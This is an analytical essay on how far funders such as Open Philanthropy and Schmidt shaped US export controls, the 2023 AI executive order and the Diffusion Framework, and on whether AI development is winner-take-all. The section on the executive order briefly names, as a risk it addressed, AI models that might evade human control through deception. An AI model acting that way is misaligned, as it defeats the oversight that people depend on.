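The Examiner quotes Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the controls. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner, which is generally hostile to the network, acknowledged that links to CSET don't mean its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

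In Schneider and Buchanan's *Ben Buchanan on AI*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalls several hypotheses that he thought were sound when he arrived in 2021 but couldn't prove. One was that AI would matter for national security, and another was that computing power was central to AI's progress. These beliefs help explain why a policy about China's military, issued a month before ChatGPT came out, limited AI chips. Someone could hold both beliefs and still expect a long contest with no permanent winner.

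The controls also had causes unrelated to CSET, which opened in January 2019, when the policy was already under way. The Bureau had been blacklisting Chinese supercomputer organizations since 2015, when it listed four that it linked to nuclear weapons work. It added five more in June 2019 and seven in April 2021. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019 and, in 2020, from chips made abroad with American tools. It also pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China.

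The big change in 2022 was the move from rules that mostly named particular organizations to rules that covered a whole country. The Bureau explained that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, so an American supplier often can't tell what a product will be used for. That problem would have pushed any administration worried about Chinese weapons toward a countrywide rule.

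Schmidt is the main rival to Open Philanthropy as a source of influence, but the two networks are hard to separate because Matheny served on Schmidt's commission, which asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. In July of that year, Sullivan told the commission's summit that the US, which had more than 35% of the world's chip-making capacity in 1990, had taken its hardware advantages for granted (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts a Politico finding that Schmidt's philanthropic venture indirectly paid the salaries of several people at the White House science office, including its later chief of staff, and adds that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies.

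Sullivan went further than the commission, which wanted the US to stay at least two generations ahead in chips. In September 2022 he called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI, according to CSIS. Someone who believes the first country to build powerful AI will win forever would want the largest possible lead, but so would a security official who simply preferred a bigger lead to a smaller one.

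Hawks in Congress probably mattered less to this rule. They helped create its legal basis, a 2018 law on export controls, but that law predates CSET and does not mention AGI. As head of the House committee on competition with China, Gallagher praised the work of Schmidt's successor group in *Chairman Gallagher's Virtual Remarks* (2023), but this was almost a year after the first controls.

Rebuilding American chip manufacturing is a plausible motive for restricting equipment, because the restrictions would slow competitors of the factories that the CHIPS Act was about to subsidize. It is a poor explanation for the restrictions on AI chips, because those cost American companies sales. Nvidia did not ask for the controls and was caught off guard by them, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* recounts that the public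 first heard of them on September 1, 2022, five weeks before the full rules came out.

The evidence of influence is therefore partial. Former CSET staff did much of the work on the policy, and its focus on computing power matches what Buchanan says he already believed. But intelligence about Chinese weapons, earlier blacklists and Schmidt's commission pointed toward the same policy. Nothing from 2022 shows that officials expected a permanent winner.

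### The October 2023 executive order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), has eight principles covering safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

Section 4 contains the rules for the most powerful models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense, to make companies report to the government. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to describe the training, its protection of the finished weights, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed,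 such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

The rules were compute governance in its original form, aimed at developers in general. They covered models that might help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The last concern is typical of researchers funded by Open Philanthropy and much less typical of defense officials.

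Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress compelled the United States to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society", but presidents talk this way about most important technologies. He also promised to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors", which would be odd if he thought only one side could survive the race. Under the order's section on large models, American cloud companies would have to report when a foreigner trained a model that might be useful for cyberattacks, but this applied to foreigners from any country.

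RAND helped write the order. Nobody involved seems to deny this, though they disagree about how much it contributed. Much of the public detail comes from a hostile letter to Matheny from Senator Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which the committee posted (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter cites Politico's report that a senior RAND scientist and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told his staff that RAND's analyses had "informed" it.

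Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott, of RAND, had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified on September 19, 2023, only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and RAND was by then advising the White House. His testimony may have described ideas already in the draft. Cruz also portrayed the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, a charge that has little to do with section 4's requirements.

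The evidence that a funded group shaped this policy is strong, at least for section 4, but the evidence that the funding itself changed the policy is less strong. Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND began that April, but Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, and officials there would probably have called them wherever they worked next. The gifts may have given them more researchers and more time to prepare useful drafts.

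RAND's success also didn't last. Trump revoked the order when he took office, and a later order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The Framework, issued a week before Biden left office, extended the chip rules to the whole world. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms restrictions could buy almost none. Everyone else, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, got a quota.

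Each of these middle countries had a quota of 790 million points of processing power for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 165,000 chips at the 2022 threshold of 4,800 points, but far fewer of the best chips. Data center companies that met strict security conditions could get more, but the Bureau set their limits to keep their clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models needed. American companies with a special authorization had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The Bureau also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order.

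The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified its export controls with intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced AI might help amateurs build chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, or improve an enemy's forces. It also cited the 2018 export control law, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology. Even this goal falls short of the winner-take-all view, because a country can keep its leadership for decades without making it irreversible.

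Few people would fear the weapons programs of Israel or the smaller NATO members, so the quotas need another explanation. One possibility is that Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting computers abroad. This explains the security conditions well, but not why approved data centers in friendly countries had to stay a year behind. That rule makes more sense if officials thought a year's lead at the frontier would be very valuable. But they may have had commercial reasons. Gibson Dunn compares the rules on where companies could put their computing power to the US government's efforts to bring chip factories back to the country.

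The private accounts are more suggestive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published days after the Framework, reported the remarks by Biden's senior officials about keeping China from getting to AI first. The officials also raised ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the reporters gave the contest with China as the reason for the chip controls. "Nothing else matters" is the reporters' paraphrase, so it doesn't settle whether the officials feared a permanent defeat.

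Triolo, who traces the Framework to compute governance, thinks the money did change the policy. The Framework resembles the ideas of people close to the funders. In 2023 Muehlhauser proposed licenses for large clusters of chips and controls on exporting the most capable models to any country, and the Framework contained versions of both.

A resemblance doesn't show who wrote the rule. Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI by then and was presumably involved, but Gibson Dunn calls the rule the product of a "broad interagency process", and the firm's long account of that process doesn't mention any think tank. Officials had also spent more than two years watching Chinese companies get around the earlier controls, so they had their own reasons to extend the rules to other countries. On this evidence, the case that the funders influenced the Framework is weak.

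Most of the Framework never took effect. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew the Framework that month and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Federal AI spending

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, an increase of about 31% a year. Congress decides how much the Pentagon receives.

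The timing of the budget requests matters more than the amounts. The Pentagon sends its request to Congress months before the fiscal year begins, so the first Trump administration wrote the 2021 request in early 2020 and the Biden administration wrote the 2024 request in early 2023. The increase therefore spans a Republican and a Democratic administration, and most of the planning for it came before ChatGPT made AGI a popular topic in Washington.

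In 2021, Schmidt's commission called for a larger increase, a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending that would have meant $4 billion on an $800 million baseline. If the commission had been the main cause of the actual increase, the 2024 request would probably have been closer to that figure.

The Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion again for 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. The administration that made the 2026 request was hostile to effective altruism.

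Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have asked for bigger military budgets, which aren't among the stated purposes of its grants to CSET, RAND, CNAS and Horizon. The contractors and Schmidt are more likely to have influenced those budgets. But the defense secretary was already calling for more AI in 2019, so even their influence is hard to separate from what the Pentagon wanted anyway.

Much more federal money went into making chips. In a second set of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), three weeks before the chip controls, Sullivan told Schmidt's group that the CHIPS Act was a bigger investment than the Manhattan Project, even after adjusting for inflation, and would reduce America's dependence on foreign chips. The Act also authorized the largest one-year percentage increase in federal funding for basic research in 70 years, but Congress had not yet provided that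 money, so he asked for it. The United States had lost many of its chip factories, which was reason enough to want more of them without any theory of AGI.

### What would have happened without the grants

Without Open Philanthropy's grants, Washington would very probably still have restricted sales of AI chips to China. The blacklists and the action against Huawei came first, Congress had passed the 2018 law, and officials had intelligence about Chinese weapons. People the foundation had not paid also feared Chinese AI. In another *Behind the Curtain* column, from June 2025, Axios wrote that Trump and Biden, who rarely agreed, both feared a world dominated by a Chinese Communist Party with superior AI. The column quoted Sacks, a fierce critic of effective altruists, on the importance of AI for future armies.

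The grants might have brought the controls sooner. In October 2022, few people in government had reason to think that computing power would decide who led in AI, and CSIS credits the administration with foresight for acting before ChatGPT made AI's importance obvious. Buchanan says he couldn't prove his case in 2021. CSET had given him and others a place to develop it, and its researchers had worked out which chips and machines China couldn't replace. Without CSET, officials might have waited until 2023, when the case was easier to make.

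A delay of a year would have mattered less than it sounds, because Chinese companies could still buy large numbers of useful AI chips throughout the rule's first year. The first version let Nvidia sell China the H800 and A800, its chips with slower links, until the Bureau changed the thresholds in October 2023. The limits on chip-making equipment also had a gap. According to CSIS, until 2024 a company could legally sell an advanced Chinese chip factory a machine made overseas, as long as no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it.

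It also isn't clear that these people needed Open Philanthropy's money. Matheny was a senior intelligence official before he founded CSET. Schmidt was rich enough to pay for a similar institute and was already paying for people inside the White House. Without the money, some of them would probably have made the same arguments somewhere else, with fewer researchers to support them.

Influence is hard to measure by removing one cause at a time. If Schmidt's commission, the intelligence reports and CSET would each have been enough to produce controls of some sort, removing any one of them would change nothing, and this method would wrongly suggest that none of them had any influence. It is fairer to conclude that the funders were one contributor among several and probably not a necessary one.

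The executive order is different because RAND supplied drafts of particular provisions. The White House would have issued some kind of order anyway, since the order builds on the administration's earlier work on civil rights and AI risk. Without RAND, though, the reporting rules for large models might have been vaguer, narrower or missing. The money may therefore have changed the content of a federal policy, in a way that pushed American companies to be more careful.

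Events in 2026 suggest that similar rules can come from people with no ties to the funders. In May, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026) reported that Trump was considering an order similar to policies his team had criticized under Biden. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he dropped it after Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied him. The episode suggests that more capable AI creates pressure for oversight even without the funders' influence. It also shows that a few people with access to a president can decide whether an order happens, which makes it more plausible that RAND's drafts mattered in 2023.

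The Framework is the hardest case. Gibson Dunn predicted in January 2025 that much of it would survive because Trump's officials would share the concerns behind it. Four months later, they withdrew it. The withdrawal suggests that the Framework depended more on who held office than the 2022 controls did, and several Biden officials had come from CSET. With different advisers, Biden might have extended the controls to a few countries known for smuggling and left the rest alone. The grants may therefore have changed this policy more than they changed the 2022 controls, through the people they had helped prepare for government. But nobody has published the drafts, emails or testimony that would show this, and industry lobbying against the Framework could also explain its quick withdrawal.

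## Is AI development winner-take-all?

Whether the winner-take-all view is true affects how to judge the people who paid to spread it. If it is true, they warned officials about one of the most important facts in world politics, but if it is false, they helped persuade a government to run risks for a prize that doesn't exist, even if they were sincere. The view is a prediction about AI that nobody has built yet, so current evidence can test parts of it but can't settle it. So far the leaders have not pulled away, and Chinese labs have stayed roughly half a year behind American ones. The best reason to expect this to change is that AI is starting to do AI research.

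### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy has helped fund, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every leading model on the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. This is evidence against a simple version of the winner-take-all view, in which any early lead grows by itself. It is weaker evidence against the views of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who expect the gap to widen mainly once AI does most of the research.

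Estimates of how far DeepSeek trailed the American frontier in 2026 seem to conflict. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Tests that both models have nearly solved can't reveal much of a gap. On a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing any results, so its eight-month estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's two-month estimate. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 has about 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given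 task, so if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The smallest estimates of the American lead over China come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the American lead on Arena had fallen from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. But people often can't tell a stronger model from a weaker one in a short exchange. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. So models 2.7% apart on Arena could be many months apart on hard tasks.

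The Beijing startup Moonshot caused the most alarm in July, when it announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 counted 19 of the 35 tests published by Moonshot on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, and 12 on which it beat Fable 5.

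Government testers in Britain and the US then tried K3 on hacking, where it did much worse (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 tasks, K3 never ran its own code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

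Even in hacking, though, the gap had been narrowing. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the British testers' finding that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, matched American models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

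| Measurement | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek on the same model | April 2026 | 2 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| British testers, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |

Apart from DeepSeek's, the estimates agree fairly well. In June, Sacks, who wanted looser chip rules, gave a similar range of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

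Reports that the American lead is now widening rely mostly on forecasts. The nine-month gap in the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) is a possibility, not a measurement. A Hindustan Times column says the evidence already showed a widening lead but gives no figures. The forecasts may well prove right, because the US has recently made catching up harder.

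These figures also compare only models that outsiders can test, so a lab that kept its best system private could be further ahead than they show.

### How the follower keeps up

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, argues that knowledge about AI leaks too fast for anyone to stay ahead. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, found that the time open models take to catch up with the first closed model of a generation has halved with each new generation.

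Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips. Such leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers learn on the job. AI methods spread easily, but making the best chips requires lithography machines that China can't buy.

China has far fewer AI chips than the US. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

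A lab with a tenth of the computing power can stay within a year of the leader because matching an old result is much cheaper than achieving a new one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has estimated how quickly the cost falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a best guess that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability will fall by a factor of 20 in the next year. If the leader has R times the follower's computing power, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the follower has to wait

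12 × ln(R) / ln(g) months

before it can afford what the leader could afford at the start. With R = 10 and g = 20, the wait is about nine months. With R = 20 it is a year. The estimate of g is very uncertain, and MIRI's range of 2 to 200 gives anything from five months to more than three years when R = 10. The formula also ignores any new chips the follower gets in the meantime.

In this simple model, the wait stays the same as long as the ratio of computing power does. This fits the roughly steady gap in capability that Epoch AI observed up to April, which it guessed was due to a similarly steady gap in computing power. On this account, a lead grows if the leader gets a larger share of the chips and shrinks if the follower finds a shortcut, but it doesn't grow by itself.

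The main shortcut is distillation, or training on a better model's answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese companies had used more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose, through over 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic was reporting nearly 200 million exchanges. CNAS (2026) says that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills, others can freely copy them from that developer.

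80,000 Hours reports that China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and that IFP thinks distillation closes roughly half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. These numbers are consistent. Four times as many chips would cut the ratio from 16 to one to four to one, which is halfway to parity counted in doublings. Closing half of a 13-month gap would leave six and a half months, which is the gap evaluators measure.

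Epoch AI also thinks distillation narrows the gap several times over but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. In one experiment, a model close to DeepSeek-R1 in size was trained on R1's answers and scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, against R1's 79.8%. A much smaller model trained the same way scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on particular tests and badly elsewhere. A developer that wants a model to reason well across many tasks still has to train it by trial and error, which takes computing power.

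Copying explains only part of China's progress. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese labs had made real innovations, many of them ways to get more out of fewer chips. DeepSeek, for example, designed a more efficient version of the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another. Moonshot says K3's gains came from design changes rather than distillation.

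In the autumn of 2026, new restrictions began to test how much the shortcuts matter. American companies got better at blocking distillation, and on November 19 the Commerce Department started requiring licenses for overseas data centers that rent Chinese companies more advanced computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Unnamed people close to the companies told Reuters, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times), that Zhipu had missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards, and that the new rule could delay it to 2027. Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. It had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy.

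Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation would hurt Chinese labs sooner, because they use other models' outputs to refine a model they already have. Limits on renting overseas computing would do more damage to the next generation of models, which labs have to train from scratch.

Chinese chips can't make up the shortfall soon. Like Anthropic, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It thinks that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. But the controls may eventually backfire. Chan expects them to speed up the development of China's chip industry, and noted that Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had supplied 90% or more before 2023. So if the gap grows to a year in 2027,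 it will show that the US can slow China down, but not that China can never recover.

No company seems close to winning permanently either, because customers switch easily. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. The founder of Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, though he said he would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter. Being ahead does bring in more money, since China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But AI has few of the network effects that keep people on a social network because their friends are there.

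### What China is trying to win

Chan also told the committee that Chinese policymakers do not have AGI as their goal. They want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government, which is the purpose of the AI Plus initiative. In his view, China is running its own races in efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. The latest Five-Year Plan makes robots and other "embodied AI" a major priority, and a new $138 billion state venture capital fund also targets them.

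The spending figures support him. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years, about $18 billion a year. In April the four biggest American spenders planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Some of the difference is due more to what Chinese companies can afford and which chips they can buy than to what Beijing wants.

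Beijing's behavior on chips is better evidence. When the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of its top chips, to China in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off, putting the long-term independence of its own chip industry ahead of faster AI progress in the short term. A government that believed the next two or three years would decide everything would probably have let them buy as many as they could.

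The Chinese government's attitude to distillation supports the same conclusion. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories.

Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba say openly that they are trying to reach AGI. Epoch AI sees signs in the newest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is moving toward a bigger push for AGI. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to get around American controls, especially on semiconductors, and Chan himself compares China's chip program to the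 Manhattan Project. China would need those chips to develop AGI, but it would also need them to make robots, phones and missiles without depending on the US.

As of late 2026, the evidence that Beijing seeks AGI above all is weak, though there is strong evidence that some Chinese companies do. Outsiders might not notice a secret program. Beijing could also change its priorities quickly if American labs seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, and it would have the talent, electricity and several strong labs to draw on.

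China's aims affect how urgent it is for the US to build transformative AI first, but not whether the first country to build it would win. The US loses less by slowing down if China isn't trying to build it too.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

If the winner-take-all view is wrong, China may have chosen the better goal. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions did so more by spreading new general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industry.

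Ding's case for this covers three industrial revolutions. Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery for many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the US overtook Britain as the leading economic power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. In the third, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s that many Americans expected it to overtake the US. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to the US having more software engineers and using computers across more of its economy.

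His argument suggests that in AI, a six-month lead in the best model matters much less than whether factories, hospitals and armies can use a good one. *Two Loops* (2026), published in March by the USCC, a congressional commission, raises a version of this concern. It argues that robots and machines across China's manufacturing base produce data that improves the models that run them, and that American chip controls do little to stop this. China also installs more industrial robots than the US, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

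This doesn't mean that China will win by spreading AI. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at producing innovations than at spreading them through its economy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake the Chinese government's plans for achievements. Qian works at GovAI, a research center that grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Other supposed Chinese advantages are also weaker than they look. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but the extra power doesn't help much without the chips to use it.

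A defender of the winner-take-all view can accept all of Ding's history and reply that AI is different. Steam engines and computers spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, and the country with the most skilled engineers had an advantage that lasted for decades. If AI can do an engineer's work, the supply of engineers depends on chips and electricity. The country with the most computing power could then lead in both inventing new technology and spreading it. New technology would arrive much faster, as Aschenbrenner expects. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who likewise think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI.

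Skeptics in the same literature answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Robots might eventually do the production, but China already has more robots than the United States. How well Ding's history applies to AI depends on how much of the work AI takes over, starting with AI research.

### AI that does AI research

The strongest claims about AI speeding up AI research, like Amodei's in January, come from the laboratories. Outside measurements show a real but smaller effect. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa measured how often contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code, meaning unusually demanding additions to the shared program. This happened on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later, which is still only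 about one day in 12. Even this increase may overstate the effect on AI research as a whole, because the people who build a coding agent are likely to be among its best users and writing code is only part of research.

In April, Epoch AI judged that AI's help to AI research was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected this to change in the next few years. Fable 5 came out in June and other models have followed, so that judgment may understate the effect now.

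Even AI that could do every part of the research might not cause an explosion. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, points out that millions of AI researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If, for illustration, research output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, a lab that went from 1,000 researchers to a million would get about 32 times the output, not 1,000 times.

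According to Epoch AI, most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few ideas that help more as training runs get larger. If so, AI researchers would soon need more chips to make further progress. Arbel and Tokson also expect diminishing returns, and think competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves.

But a shortage of chips would hurt China more. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, and under the same square-root rule it would work at about a third of the leader's speed. Epoch AI also warns, without giving a calculation, that automated research could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. This is the strongest argument for expecting a break with the past, and it matches the case in the earlier calculation where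 the leader's advantage keeps growing instead of leveling off.

Whether AI development is winner-take-all depends a lot on secrecy. Under the formula for catching up, a tenfold gap in computing power means a nine-month wait for the follower. If automated research made the computing power needed to match old results fall ten times as fast, and new methods leaked as quickly as they do today, that wait would shrink to less than one month. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability but would have only weeks to use its advantage. If the leader kept its methods and best models secret, the follower would have to make every discovery itself and could not distill the leader's best models.

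Leading labs have so far released most of what they build because they need the revenue. A lab that believed it was in an intelligence explosion might stop releasing its models, or the government might make it stop. In June, the Trump administration was already debating how Anthropic should release its newest models because of worries about safety and national security. But labs leak secrets, as Aschenbrenner warned, and Arbel and Tokson think private data centers are easier targets for spies than the government's nuclear secrets.

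Experts were divided even before these measurements. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This forecast is about the speed of progress, not whether one country would keep the benefits.

### Findings that would favor each side

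The table lists results that would make a fair-minded person more confident in one view or the other.

| Question | Favors the winner-take-all view | Favors ordinary competition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gap grow? | It widens through several generations of models, even while Chinese labs can still rent chips abroad | It stays within the 4 to 14 months of 2023 to 2025, or shrinks |
| Can rivals copy? | No rival matches a secret system within a year | Rivals match it in months, as DeepSeek did with o1 |
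| Does AI speed up research? | Progress at one lab speeds up several times over and rivals' progress doesn't | All the labs speed up within months of each other, or research stalls for lack of chips |
| Does a lead bring power? | The leader can find submarines or stop missiles, and its rival can't respond in time | A country a year behind can still deter an attack |

The evidence up to December 2026 favors ordinary competition on the first two questions. On the third, AI is helping more with research, but nobody has published evidence that one lab is speeding up while its rivals aren't. Nobody has a way to test the fourth, which matters most because a leader that can't disable its rivals' weapons can't stop them from catching up.

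The results in the middle column might also appear only after one country had already won, so a government has to decide how much to risk without them. Someone who gives a permanent victory a 5% chance may still want to keep the best chips from China, since the downside is modest. But a 5% chance is a poor reason to cut safety testing, because the damage from an accident with very powerful AI could be permanent too.

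## Have both parties moved away from the idea?

People who say that Washington has given up the winner-take-all view usually point to Trump's AI advisers, who said in 2025 that AGI was not close. Others point to Democrats who want to ban superintelligence. A politician can hold either position without the other.

The winner-take-all view, that the first country to build transformative AI will gain a lead rivals can't undo, is different from the race narrative, that AI is a contest America has to win. Someone can hold both beliefs and still want AI slowed down. Amodei thinks the leader in AI may become hard to catch, yet in September 2026 he called for slower development while still asking for chip controls on China. Sacks doubts that one model will leave the others behind, but he wants America to win and opposes government action to slow anyone down.

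### What there was to abandon

There is little evidence that Biden's officials ever held the winner-take-all view. They gave military reasons for the 2022 chip controls, and their private remarks about keeping China from getting to AI first could mean several things. Sullivan's demand that year for the largest possible lead is the statement by a senior official that most suggests this view, but he has since described a policy that sounds more like managing a long rivalry. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the approach in the second half of Biden's term was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to prevent conflict.

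Biden's record supports him in part. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That October Biden also signed a national security memorandum telling agencies to use more AI, with limits meant to prevent surveillance of Americans and other abuses. The AI Now Institute is harsher, calling the government under both Biden and Trump the "chief enabler" of a race to AGI. Both presidents helped American companies get ahead, but a government that only wanted to lead an important industry would have done the same.

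The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in 2024 from the congressional commission on China, whose members are chosen by leaders of both parties. Neither party adopted this advice as its platform. So critics who say both parties moved away from the winner-take-all view first have to show that either party as a whole had accepted it.

### Republicans redefine winning

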